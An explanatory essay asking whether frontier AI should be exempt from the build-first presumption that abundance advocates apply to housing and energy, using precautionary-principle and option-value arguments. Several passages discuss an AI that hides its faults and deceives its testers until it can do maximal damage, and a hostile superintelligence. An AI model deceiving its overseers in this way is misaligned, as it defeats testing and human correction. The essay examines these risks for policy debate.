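# Irreversible and catastrophic risk as a reason to treat frontier AI as an exception to building first

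## The case against vetoes and the question AI raises for it

Supporters of the exception argument think the most capable AI systems call for precaution even if societies are generally far too cautious about building things. They want governments to approve homes, power lines and reactors faster, and they also want limits on the companies that develop the most advanced AI. They argue that an AI system outside human control might do worldwide, permanent damage that is hard to foresee, while the damage from a badly planned apartment block is local, familiar and mostly repairable. Critics suspect special pleading, because opponents of ordinary projects also tend to think the project they oppose is an exception.

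The argument matters most to the American "abundance" movement, a loose coalition of progressives, libertarians and some conservatives who blame shortages of housing and energy largely on rules that slow building. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022, and *Abundance*, his 2025 book with the columnist Ezra Klein, brought the agenda into national politics.

### How vetoes pile up

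The political scientist Francis Fukuyama uses the word "vetocracy" for a system in which so many parties can block or delay a decision that little gets done. A project can fail in such a system even if no gatekeeper is especially hostile. If it needs ten approvals and has an independent 90 percent chance of getting each, it will get all ten only about 35 percent of the time.

Much of the American system of vetoes dates from the 1970s. Reason's *The Abundance Agenda Promises Everything to Everyone All at Once*, a 2023 account from a libertarian magazine, draws on the historian Paul Sabin to explain its origins. Activists and writers such as Rachel Carson, Jane Jacobs and Ralph Nader had attacked government for letting companies pollute and for bulldozing private property to build megaprojects. Legislators responded by letting citizens sue agencies that broke the new environmental rules or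 disclosed too little about the projects they approved. States passed their own laws, which were often broader. Under the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970, residents can challenge the approval of a single-family house. In the same years, cities tightened their zoning codes and gave neighbors more say, through hearings and referendums, over what the codes still allowed.

Delay then follows more or less automatically. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a large project before approving it. Opponents can sue, arguing that the study left something out, and a court that agrees can make the agency redo the work, so agencies write longer studies to protect themselves. In his 2025 essay *From Paralysis to Progress*, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier puts the average time for an environmental impact statement at three years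 for certain projects and notes that many take much longer.

The SunZia transmission line shows how the steps add up. Its developers proposed it in 2006 to carry wind power about 550 miles from New Mexico to Arizona, and applied to the federal land agency in 2008. The agency approved a route in 2015, after a long dispute with the military about a nearby missile range. New Mexico's regulators turned the project down in 2018. A change of route required another federal review, and construction began in September 2023, seventeen years after the proposal. Tribes and conservation groups sued a few months later. Permits do not account for all seventeen years, because developers of a line that size also have to find customers and financing. But both are harder to find while nobody knows whether the line will be allowed.

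Vetoes also hamper small projects. Los Angeles unveiled a bus-stop shade called La Sombrita, a piece of metal that cast almost no shadow. According to Reason, its main advantage was that city workers could hang it from an existing pole, while a proper shelter would have needed sign-offs from across the city bureaucracy. A veto can also harm a project without being used, because its holder can ask for something in return for approval, and these concessions add up until the project costs too much. Klein calls this "everything bagel liberalism".

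### Building first as a presumption

Critics of vetocracy respond with build-first reasoning, the presumption that a project should go ahead unless someone shows strong reasons against it. Like the presumption of innocence, it settles what to do when the evidence is inconclusive. Someone who accepts it can still think that some projects are terrible.

The main argument against vetoes is that the people who attend hearings do not represent everyone affected. Frazier observes that homeowners who already live nearby are almost always overrepresented at zoning hearings, while the people who would live in the new homes are missing, often because they do not yet know that they would live there. The journalist Jerusalem Demsas made a similar complaint about infrastructure in *The Atlantic*, quoted by Reason, writing that community input is "biased toward the status quo" and favors a small group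 of residents. An official who faithfully weighs what people say at such a hearing will therefore undercount the benefits of building. The harms are often small, such as lost parking or a longer shadow over a garden, but the neighbors who fear them have a strong incentive to describe them vividly.

Some of the harm done by blocking goes unrecorded. A developer who expects a long fight may build elsewhere or not apply, and no hearing takes place on homes that nobody proposed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), also points to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss far more than one likes a gain of the same size. People judging a risky activity tend to dwell on what they might lose from it and disregard what they forgo by stopping it. If that is right, even a fair hearing with everybody present would tend to end in refusal, and a presumption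 in favor of building helps offset that bias.

Critics on the left reject the presumption in favor of building even for physical projects, the kind it was meant for. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem* (2026) describes how Elon Musk's company xAI began operating a large data center in Memphis without going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, some city council members knew nothing of the operation, and the fumes spread over a community that already had badly polluted air. In this case, the neighbors were the people absent from the decision. A build-first supporter can reply that a fixed limit on emissions, enforced equally against everyone, would have protected them without giving anyone a discretionary veto. That is a good reply, but it concedes that the argument from absent parties favors whoever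 is absent, and that is not always the person who wants to build.

### Frontier AI and the forms of precaution

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the training of their successors. General-purpose models differ from narrow systems, such as software that only sorts job applications. The definition includes the training of successors because much of the present worry is about recursive self-improvement, which *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) explains as powerful models building still more powerful ones. The feared end point is superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

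Public debate often conflates data centers with frontier AI. The New Republic argues that the data-center boom exposes a contradiction in the abundance movement. The movement maintains that America cannot build, yet companies are building data centers at great speed, and the residents who resist them rely on the same hearings, air-quality standards and lawsuits that the movement wants to cut back. In a passage quoted by the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of the movement, Demsas replied that data-center developers have little trouble building and need no movement to help them, unlike people trying to build housing in cities with the tightest housing markets. Her reply explains why abundance groups need not campaign for data centers, but it does not settle whether residents should be able to stop one. By The New Republic's count, residents have blocked or delayed projects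 worth tens of billions of dollars. This dispute is a side issue for the argument that frontier AI is an exception, because complaints about water, fumes and electricity bills are the usual complaints about large buildings, and someone who favors building first should judge them as such. The model that a company trains in a data center might deserve separate treatment.

Precaution toward such models can range from disclosure rules to bans. Disclosure is the mildest form, since a developer reports its work but can continue it. Frazier lists three American examples from the milder half of the range: the reporting duties in Colorado's AI Act, the audits in a bill then before New York's legislature, and a Vermont proposal for a new government body to oversee AI. Licensing would be stricter, because a developer would need permission before training or releasing a model. Pauses and bans go further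 than licensing. A pause stops work for a period or until developers meet some condition, while a ban outlaws it, as the Sanders–Casar bill of September 2026 would do for superintelligence.

A disclosure rule lets work continue while experts argue about the danger, whereas a licensing rule stops it until the developer has won the argument. A person can support disclosure and still hold the build-first presumption about AI, but supporting a license reverses that presumption. A call for "precaution for AI" is therefore not enough to show that someone is being inconsistent, because it could mean either kind of rule.

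### Two precautionary principles

Environmental law has dealt with the same question for longer, and its best-known answer, the precautionary principle, has weak and strong forms. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains the weak form: "Where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage ..."

This requires less than people often suppose. It applies only above a threshold of harm, keeps a cost test, and does not prescribe any particular measure. It only rules out unfinished science as an excuse for doing nothing.

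The strong form of the precautionary principle moves the burden of proof to those who propose an activity. The United Nations World Charter for Nature came close to this in 1982, stating that where "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities should not proceed." The Wingspread Declaration, which a meeting of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued in Wisconsin in 1998, says outright that "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public," should bear the burden of proof. It calls for precautionary measures against any activity that threatens health or the environment, "even if some cause-and-effect relationships are not established scientifically". Unlike the Rio Declaration, it does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

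Sunstein argues that the strong form of the precautionary principle gives no guidance. Approving a new drug, for example, exposes patients to undiscovered side effects, while withholding it leaves them exposed to the disease. A rule that forbids every step that creates a risk of harm forbids both. It seems usable only because people overlook one of the risks. Sunstein still thinks regulators can act before they are certain of harm. He considers it sensible to spend money against a small chance of disaster, as governments do against terrorism, and compares this limited precaution to insurance. His objection is to a rule for all risks. A rule for one class of harms could escape it, though its defenders would still have to count the risks that their precautions create.

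Wingspread contradicts build-first reasoning because the two place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Rio is compatible with build-first reasoning, since someone can presume in favor of building and still hold that, where damage might be serious or irreversible, incomplete science is a poor reason to leave out an affordable safeguard. Most of the argument about AI is over how much further than Rio anyone can go without giving up the presumption in favor of building.

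### The charge of inconsistency

Frazier thinks abundance supporters should apply the lessons of housing to AI. Writing while Congress was considering a moratorium on state AI laws, he called AI the movement's first high-stakes test. Reporting duties and audits may each look harmless, he argues, but together they produce "procedure-induced paralysis", in which small firms and public-interest projects give up, move away or sell themselves to companies that can afford the lawyers. Useful inventions then never appear, just as families never move into housing that is blocked. He still wants a federal framework that sets measurable outcomes for safety and fairness, but lets developers choose how to meet them.

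This is a persuasive warning about fifty different sets of paperwork, but a weaker argument about frontier AI, because his examples mix different kinds of laws. Colorado's act is mostly about AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, while the New York bill was aimed at the largest models. The housing analogy also has the problem that Memphis showed. If a frontier system caused a disaster, most of its victims would have had no say at any hearing either.

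The other charge is about motive. In August 2026 James Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI frontier models as America's new frontier*, complained that the "AI safety establishment" was printing "permission slips". The following month the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic over the danger of human extinction, and dozens of politicians called for new safety rules. Pethokoukis (2026), in *AI Techno-Panic Finds a Home in the Abundance Movement*, wrote that the resulting calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence "were inevitable". He attributed them to an aversion, found across the political spectrum, to the risk and disruption that come with economic dynamism. On this view, an abundance supporter who favors a ban has adopted the attitude that the movement exists to oppose.

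Prominent abundance writers, including Thompson and Matthew Yglesias, take the danger seriously. In *A simple plan to save the world from rogue A.I*, Yglesias (2026) wants to prevent "a reckless sprint to recursive self-improvement" and asks skeptics to state their doubts about the risk itself instead of calling the worriers weird. He has a point, since a timid person can be right about a danger. Still, examining why people are afraid has some value. Build-first writers routinely attribute opposition to housing to bias, and Sunstein notes that unfamiliar risks alarm people more than familiar ones, even when the familiar ones are statistically larger. Anyone who explains neighbors' opposition to an apartment block this way should also explain why the same reasoning does not apply to their own fear of AI.

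A presumption in favor of building allows exceptions. Someone who thinks a city should approve almost every apartment block can still want it to refuse one on top of a leaking gas main. But to be consistent, they must justify an exception with a reason they would also accept from an opponent of housing. "People are frightened of it" fails that test, and so does "nobody has proved it safe", which is the Wingspread rule and would stop a good deal of housing. An exception for frontier AI would have to rest on some feature of the harm it could cause that the harms from apartments and power lines lack.

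## The exception argument, premise by premise

Supporters of the exception argument usually name three such features. The damage from frontier AI could be permanent, it could reach everyone, and nobody understands it well. Written out in steps, their argument runs like this:

1. Build-first reasoning is sound where people can correct a mistake afterwards, where the damage stays in one place, and where they can foresee roughly what might go wrong.
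2. Housing and power lines meet these conditions.
3. Frontier AI may meet none of them.
4. So the presumption in favor of building does not carry over to frontier AI.

The claims about housing and AI are empirical. The claim about what build-first reasoning depends on is more philosophical, and people who make the argument rarely defend it.

### Why the kind of harm would matter

A presumption in favor of building lets some bad projects through. Its defenders accept this because they think wrongful refusals do more harm in total than wrongful approvals, which is plausible only while the harm from a wrongful approval is limited. If a new apartment block floods the basements next door, the city can make the owner fix the drains. The damage in the meantime is confined to one street, and engineers know enough about runoff to have written a rule beforehand.

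Suppose a project brings a gain B if it goes well and a loss L if it goes badly, and the chance of its going badly is p. Building is worthwhile on average when (1 − p)B is greater than pL, which means p is less than B/(B + L). If the loss would be as large as the gain, building is worthwhile when success is more likely than failure. If the loss would be 99 times the gain, building is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below 1 percent. Being able to repair or contain the damage keeps L down. Foresight helps people estimate p, which they need to do to tell whether it is below the threshold.

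Michael Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives a good example of a correctable error in the de Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner. Three Comets crashed in the first year and sales never recovered, but other manufacturers studied the failures and learned to build much safer planes. Nielsen calls this a "safety loop", and it works well when customers bear a risk immediately and can see it. The crashes killed people, but the industry could examine the wreckage and try again.

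One can object that the presumption also rests on the absence of future residents from hearings and the bias of loss aversion, neither of which has to do with repair. Both points apply to AI. For example, a patient whom an AI-designed drug would cure in ten years can't speak at today's hearings. So even if frontier AI fails all three conditions, part of the case for building first still holds.

The objection is correct, but it has less force for AI than for housing. Suppose that fear leads people to exaggerate a loss tenfold. If they think an apartment block would do five times as much harm as good, it would actually do half as much harm as good, and the city should approve it even if the harm is certain. If they think an AI system could do 99 times as much harm as good, correcting for the same bias raises the acceptable chance of disaster from 1 percent to about 9 percent. That is a big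 change, but the developer still has to show that the chance of disaster is no higher than that.

Libertarians often defend the presumption on different grounds, that people need nobody's permission to use what they own. On that view, too, people have no right to impose serious harm on others without their consent, and a worldwide disaster would be the largest such harm possible. Libertarians might still ask for better evidence that the disaster is likely.

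### Aaronson's analogy with nuclear power

An exchange between two bloggers in early 2023 shows how someone can accept the case for building first and still treat AI as an exception. Many people had written to Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, to say that the company was risking the future of humanity. Aaronson (2023) answered them in *Should GPT exist?* with the history of nuclear power.

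The activists who fought reactors in the 1970s and 1980s felt sure that they were saving the world from meltdowns, radioactive waste and the spread of nuclear weapons. In Aaronson's telling, they tied the industry up in bureaucracy and drove its costs ever higher, which forced the world to burn more fossil fuel and helped bring about the climate crisis. Their certainty was "as misplaced as it's possible to be". (The history may be less tidy than this, since reactors are also expensive to finance, but delay is part of what makes them expensive.)

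He then undercuts his own example by adding that warming from fossil fuels may turn out to be all that prevents another ice age, in which case the activists saved civilization after all. The lesson he draws is mostly to be less confident in predictions. He declines to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for AI, whether utopian or catastrophic, and proposes to "hold our fire" until more is known. He suggests that curiosity should outweigh fear until AI does some tiny fraction of the harm that people accept from cars, power saws and toasters.

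That test suits cars, which do their harm in thousands of separate accidents. It would give no warning of a harm that came all at once. Aaronson also does not apply build-first reasoning to extinction. He defines a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept for the answers to humanity's greatest questions, and says his own might be as high as 0.02. By the calculation above, someone who accepts at most a 2 percent risk treats the loss as 49 times as large as the gain. A reader replied in the comments that nobody could reasonably put the danger below 30 percent, so Aaronson's own limit was a reason to reject his position. Aaronson had already conceded that, for anyone who thinks AI is likely to wipe out humanity, nothing else is relevant. He and the people who wrote to him disagree mainly about how likely disaster is.

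### Alexander's reply

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes a widely read blog, answered in March 2023 with *Kelly Bets on Civilization*. He accepts the point about nuclear power and extends it. He argues that institutional review boards, which must approve research on human subjects, have held up valuable medical studies to prevent trivial harms, and that reviews meant to make construction harmless have helped cause homelessness and ruinous rents. He agrees with nearly all of the build-first case but refuses to apply it to AI, for two reasons. The first is the risk of ruin, since a gambler should never stake everything on a single bet. The second concerns how people should use the record of past technologies.

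Aaronson puts AI in a reference class, a group of similar cases whose record is a guide to the next one. He argues that new technologies that frightened people have mostly turned out well, so AI probably will too. Alexander replies that knowledge of the particular case can outweigh the record of the class. He imagines Osama bin Laden opening a laboratory to make a supervirus and protesting that exaggerated fears of progress have killed more people than progress has. Bin Laden might be right about the history, but it would still be reasonable to shut the laboratory, because everyone can see what it is for and how it would kill people.

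Evidence supports treating a technology as an exception only if it is more likely to appear when the technology is disastrous than when it is harmless. Suppose that one new technology in a thousand is disastrous, and that some evidence is a hundred times more likely to appear for a disastrous technology than for a harmless one. Finding that evidence raises the chance that a technology is disastrous from 0.1 percent to about 9 percent. But if people could tell an equally alarming story about a harmless technology, the story is not evidence, and the chance stays at 0.1 percent. The evidence against Bin Laden's laboratory passes this test easily, while whether the case against AI does depends on how good the particular evidence is.

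Opponents of nuclear power could also point to a specific and real mechanism, the melting of a reactor core, so an exception for AI needs more than a plausible way for things to go wrong. Alexander offers more. "All other technologies fail in predictable and limited ways," he writes, but he worries that a faulty AI would pretend to work well until it could do the most damage, and that people might not discover the fault until a great many copies were in use. A reactor cannot deliberately hide a defect from its inspectors. If an AI system could, the tests that normally reveal errors would give false reassurance, and nothing like the inquiry into the Comet would begin until it was too late. This is the best reason in the exchange for treating AI differently, because it explains why the usual way of correcting mistakes might fail.

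### Buterin, Hammond and Nielsen

Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that AI does not belong in the same class as earlier technologies. In his essay *My techno-optimism* (November 2023), he supports technology in general, saying that even a decade's delay does enormous harm and that people who opposed inventions like the telephone and the airplane have always turned out wrong on balance. But he considers AI a new type of mind that could overtake human beings, so its precedents would be events like humans surpassing monkeys or multicellular life surpassing single cells. He also argues that a hostile superintelligence might leave no survivors, whereas climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave some places intact, where people could rebuild.

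His class has too few members, with too little in common, to give a probability. It does show that "new technology" is only one of the classes AI belongs to, so anyone who relies on the record of new technologies needs a reason for choosing that class. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praises the essay but doubts Buterin's argument that societies which insist on human control would lose out to those that let machines decide. Nielsen points out that chess is fiercely competitive and computers play it far better than people, yet humans still run the game and its world championship.

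The economist Samuel Hammond argues in *Ninety-five Theses on AI* (2024) that a person can want to accelerate housing, transport, health care and space travel and still be concerned about AI. He thinks the spread of AI is inevitable but superintelligence is not, because only two or three companies are racing to build it and they could choose not to. People could use advanced AI to cure diseases and speed up science without building superintelligence. If he is right, the exception should cover the attempt to build superintelligence, and much of what frontier models do could stay under the ordinary presumption in favor of building first.

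Nielsen's concern extends beyond AI. He fears that science will one day uncover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that a small group could use to do catastrophic damage to humanity, such as a recipe for a deadly pandemic that anyone could make at home. He says he would probably leave the problem to later generations if superintelligence were not on the horizon, because people have coped surprisingly well with dangerous technology so far. But superintelligence might lead to such discoveries faster than anyone can prepare for them.

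These writers agree that AI is exceptional but fear different dangers. Alexander fears a system that deceives its makers. Building AI that reliably obeyed its developers would remove that danger but not Nielsen's, because an obedient system would also obey a doomsday cult. Buterin also worries about a dictator who no longer needs human soldiers or informers and so can never be overthrown, and Hammond expects a rapid leap in AI to destabilize governments even if the technology works as intended. A skeptic may suspect that people who give such different reasons for the same conclusion settled on the conclusion first. Supporters can answer that having several independent ways to fail makes at least one failure more likely. Both could be true. In practice, a remedy for one danger may do nothing for another. For example, a license that tested only for obedience would miss the danger Nielsen describes.

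Nielsen also explains why the mechanism is hard to specify. If people today can describe a route to disaster in detail, then finding it did not take superhuman intelligence, so the dangers peculiar to superintelligence would be the ones nobody can yet describe. This may well be true, but it is awkward to tell a skeptic, because the absence of a convincing scenario is then no longer evidence against the danger. Nielsen accepts that asking for details is reasonable. He notes that when Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about the atomic bomb, they could say which materials would split and how that would lead to an explosion.

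### Whether one property is enough

People usually list "irreversible, global and poorly understood" together, as if an exception required all three. None is enough on its own. A reservoir that floods a valley does permanent damage, but the damage is local and predictable, and most supporters of building would at least consider the reservoir. Nobody fully understands how a new phone app will affect its users' habits, but few people want to require licenses for phone apps.

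Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are a harder case because they combined two of the properties, causing harm that was global and that nobody had foreseen. As Nielsen tells it, early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people, so manufacturers switched to CFCs. These turned out to damage the ozone layer, which protects the whole planet, and scientists took decades to understand the damage. People still corrected the harm after governments agreed to phase CFCs out under the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer, came to support the change, having started looking for substitutes more than a decade earlier.

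The ozone case counts against any version of the exception argument that relies on global reach and poor understanding alone. Nielsen had earlier found such cases encouraging, noting that people are quite good at giving up dangerous technologies, even very profitable ones. But the ozone layer thinned slowly enough for scientists to find the cause, diplomats to negotiate and chemists to develop a replacement. With a faster-acting chemical, the same governments and companies might have failed. Whether people can correct a harm depends partly on how quickly it arrives, and several of the fears about AI concern speed.

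The argument rests mainly on permanence and global reach, which together make the loss enormous and rule out another try. Poor understanding is not strictly necessary, because if everyone knew for certain that a machine would kill all of humanity, the case against building it would be stronger than it is for AI. But poor understanding removes the remedy that build-first supporters usually prefer to a veto, which is a fixed standard that anyone can meet. Nobody can write such a standard for a danger they cannot describe, whereas a city can limit fumes because it knows what fumes do.

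The same ignorance makes strict regulation harder to defend, because a licensing office would have to decide which models are safe and would know no more than anyone else. Hammond thinks it unwise to write comprehensive AI laws at a turning point in the technology, when what they would regulate keeps changing. Poor understanding weakens the presumption in favor of building, but it doesn't show that a regulator would do better.

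### From losing the presumption to making a rule

If all the premises are true, the conclusion is still modest. It takes away a rule for settling doubtful cases. Frontier AI would have to stand on its merits, with its benefits counted in full, and it might win. The stronger conclusion, a Wingspread rule for AI, does not follow. To get there, or to any particular law, the argument needs a further premise:

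5. The danger is likely enough, and the proposed measure reduces it enough, to justify what the measure costs, including any new dangers it creates.

This needs a separate argument for each measure, and it is harder to defend for stricter ones. Disclosure is a light requirement. Hammond supports safety tests and disclosure for models that cost more than $100 million to train, partly for the option value, meaning the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. He considers most other proposals for AI regulation premature or badly designed, and wants to combine targeted oversight of the leading companies with broad deregulation elsewhere. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is near could accept all of this.

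Buterin's second essay, *d/acc* (2025), shows how much depends on the extra premise. He admits that in 2023 he offered only vague appeals not to build dangerous AI, and no specific way to slow it down. The criticism he found most compelling was that superintelligence might arrive before anyone could build the defenses he favored. He therefore asks what he would support if the risk were high and the danger perhaps five years away. He starts with legal liability, mainly for users but also for companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. Liability fits build-first reasoning well because it leaves people free to build and makes them pay for the damage. But it cannot deal with the worst case, since nobody would be left to sue or compensate after an extinction.

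If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. One way would be to build industrial AI chips that stop working unless they receive new signatures every week from three international bodies. The signatures would keep either all the chips running or none, so no government could use the system to switch off a rival. Developers would notice little until there were signs of danger. The proposal depends on a warning coming in time and on the three bodies acting on it. It also depends on dangerous AI continuing to need industrial hardware, although Buterin himself warns against rules that fit only the present, a criticism he makes of SB 1047. That California bill was written by Scott Wiener, who has also written laws to speed up housing. It applied to models that cost over $100 million to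 train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Nielsen considers a tax on dangerous AI equal to the harm it might do to others. He notes that the right tax on a system able to wipe out humanity would be essentially unlimited, which amounts to a ban. For less dangerous systems, officials would have to put a price on the danger, and they can hardly agree on one even for carbon. The American government's estimate of the damage from a tonne of emissions was roughly $50 under Obama, less than $10 under Trump and over $200 under Biden.

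Other proposals target the speed of progress. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz defends an open letter about AI development. He says its signers mostly want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and object only to an explosive acceleration beyond that. The signers can keep most of the build-first presumption, but they have to show that such an acceleration is a real prospect. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes a more demanding plan from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who think superintelligence must be delayed for the benefits of highly capable AI to outweigh the disruption.

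At the strict end, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, propose an international agreement to halt dangerous advances while letting people keep using AI applications that are already safe. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Because the parties do not trust each other, the agreement relies on verification. A supporter therefore has to believe both that superintelligence would be dangerous and that inspectors could catch a secret training run.

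## What irreversibility means and when it justifies waiting

In one sense every loss is irreversible, not only the harm that supporters of the exception argument say frontier AI could do. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, gives the example of a man who plays tennis instead of working and can never have that afternoon again. Delaying an oil project by five years also causes a permanent loss, because nobody has the oil during those years. By this standard, refusing a building permit is as irreversible as granting one, since a family that spends three years in a cramped flat while the city argues over a new block never gets those years back.

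People who worry about irreversible harm usually mean a large change for the worse that is very hard to undo. Some harms are harder to undo than others. Foresters can replant a felled wood for a price, but no sum of money brings back people killed by polluted air. A usable definition of irreversible harm is harm that nobody can undo later at an acceptable cost. The philosopher Neil Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of "irreversible" and asks whether each is purely descriptive or partly evaluative. The sense that matters for policy is partly evaluative because it depends on what cost is acceptable, so two people can agree on all the facts about a harm and still disagree about whether it is irreversible.

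Permanence alone does not justify precaution, as Sunstein illustrates with the loss of a wisdom tooth. American judges reason similarly when asked to halt a project during a lawsuit. They require the threatened harm to be serious as well as irreparable.

### Lost flexibility and unique losses

Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two separate ideas in mind when they call a harm irreversible. One, from economics, is that an irreversible step removes choices people might want later, when they know more. The other, from environmental ethics, is that some things are unique and cannot be replaced. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, applies both ideas to medicine and public health.

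The extinction of tigers would be a unique loss. Even if the government gave people exactly what they would have paid to save tigers, most would feel that money was the wrong kind of compensation. Some philosophers say the same about destroying a wild river and replacing it with an artificial one, because people valued the old river partly for its origins and history. But tigers and rivers are not infinitely valuable. People will pay only so much to protect an endangered species, and they take some precautions but not others even for their own children.

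Irreversibility as lost flexibility gives a reason to spend more on precautions than the expected damage alone would justify, and economists can estimate how much more. Irreversibility as uniqueness, as Sunstein concedes, does not favor any particular policy. It is mainly a reason not to treat the loss as something a large enough gain elsewhere would offset. Human extinction would be irreversible in both senses. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would mostly be a loss of flexibility, though a terrible one. Only the flexibility idea leads to a definite rule about when to wait, so it matters more for the dispute over building first.

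### The value of keeping a choice open

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, the economists Arrow and Fisher (1974) consider whether to preserve a virgin redwood forest or open it to logging. The authorities can preserve the forest this year and still log it next year, but they cannot undo logging. Preserving the forest therefore has an extra benefit, called option value, because it lets them decide later. The authorities should count the loss of that option against logging. Doing so may justify leaving the trees standing for now even though their best current estimate favors cutting them down.

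Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, state the conditions for this result. The future benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and it must be possible to learn about the benefits in the meantime. Delay can then be the best choice even if waiting is costly.

Sunstein bases his Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this result. Under this principle, regulators facing an irreversible loss of unknown size, likelihood or timing should be willing to pay something to keep their options open. He compares this to an investor buying land with gold under it. Mining may cost too much today, but the owner can start if the cost falls. Similarly, people who live where divorce is difficult have reason to take longer choosing whom to marry. Sunstein admits that the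 principle is vague, since the right amount to pay depends on the details of each case. His separate Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle concerns the size of a disaster.

### A worked example

Suppose a company can deploy a new technology now or one period later. Deploying now brings a gain of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it brings another 10 if the technology is safe (probability 0.9) or a loss of 120 if it is not (probability 0.1). The expected value of deploying now is 10 + (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 120) = 7. If the only alternative were never to deploy, the company should deploy now.

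But the company can also wait. Suppose one period of research will reveal for certain whether the technology is safe. By waiting, the company gives up the first gain of 10 and deploys only if the technology proves safe, for an expected value of 0.9 × 10, or 9. That is 2 more than the expected value of deploying now, even though deploying now would do more good than harm on average.

Suppose instead that the company could withdraw the technology as soon as the truth came out, before it did any damage. Deploying now would then bring 10 in the first period and an expected 9 in the second, for a total of 19. The best decision changes from waiting to deploying, even though the technology is just as likely to be unsafe as before. The argument for building first is most convincing in cases like this, because people get the benefits immediately and can still correct a mistake.

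Suppose now that the delay reveals the truth with probability *q*, rather than with certainty, and that withdrawal is again impossible. If the research fails, the company should not deploy in the second period, because the expected gain would be 9 and the expected loss 12. Waiting is therefore worth 9*q*, which beats deploying now only if *q* is greater than 7/9, or about 78 percent. With an even chance of learning the truth, waiting is worth only 4.5, and the company should deploy now even though it could never undo the harm.

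Irreversibility therefore justifies delay only when we can learn something by waiting. Anyone who wants to postpone a technology for this reason should be able to say what researchers will study in the meantime and why they are likely to find an answer.

This lesson applies only when deploying now looks worthwhile on current evidence. If the possible loss is below 100, the company should deploy immediately, even if waiting would certainly reveal the truth. If the loss is above 190, deploying now does more harm than good on average, so the company should hold back whether or not it expects to learn anything. Option value affects the decision only when the loss is between 100 and 190. Many people who fear AI think the possible loss is far above 190, so they are relying on the size of the loss, which requires a different argument.

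A company may also be able to learn without waiting. Suppose it can run a trial at a tenth of the full scale, gaining 1 in the first period and learning the truth before anyone is harmed. The trial is worth 1 + 9, or 10, which is more than either waiting or full deployment. Supporters of building first can fairly ask why AI developers should not do the same. One answer is Alexander's fear of a system that hides its faults. But if developers would learn nothing from a small trial because the system can fool its testers, they would also learn nothing from another year of the same tests, so a delay would be useful only if it produced better ones.

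Another reason to wait is that people can use the delay to make a technology safer. In the example, if nobody learns whether the technology is safe, engineers would have to cut the possible loss from 120 to below 20 for waiting to beat immediate deployment. That is a large reduction for one period, although a defense against a specific danger, such as a vaccine, might achieve it.

### When the precaution is hard to undo

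In the forest and in the worked example, being cautious means doing nothing for a while. Regulation, by contrast, requires someone to act, and some of what people spend on it cannot be recovered. Power companies that install scrubbers to clean their smoke cannot get their money back if scientists later find the smoke harmless. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) quotes the economist Charles Kolstad, who observed in 1996 that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment.

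Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows that the irreversible costs of a policy are a reason to wait before adopting it, while irreversible damage is a reason to adopt it early. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores both. In his numerical example, a policy would end the emissions of a pollutant at a cost of $2 billion and bring expected benefits of $2.5 billion, so ordinary analysis would favor adopting it now. In ten years, however, the government will know whether the pollutant is half as harmful as it now seems or one and a half times as harmful, and each is equally likely. Waiting saves an expected $1.330 billion, because the government may never have to pay for the policy, and costs $1.243 billion in extra pollution, so waiting is slightly better.

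Pindyck then makes the damage harder to reverse. In the first version, 2 percent of the accumulated pollutant disappears naturally each year. If only 1 percent does, waiting costs $1.492 billion, and the government should adopt the policy immediately. The slower decay also makes the damage larger, since every ton does harm for longer. The example therefore does not separate the effect of permanence from the effect of size, and in practice the two often occur together.

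He also shows that greater uncertainty about the harm strengthens the case for waiting, even though it makes the worst case worse. Suppose the pollutant might turn out to be either harmless or twice as harmful as expected, with the average unchanged. It is then better to wait, even with the slower decay. If the pollutant turns out to be very harmful, the government will adopt the policy in ten years anyway. If it turns out to be harmless, a government that acted early will have wasted the whole $2 billion. Greater uncertainty makes this potential loss larger.

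A skeptic about AI regulation could cite this in support. But in Pindyck's example, the government can always decide in ten years, and the worst that can happen in the meantime is ten more years of pollution. If the unregulated activity might destroy the government, or everyone, within those ten years, waiting would no longer keep the choice open. As in the ozone case, much depends on how soon the worst harm would occur.

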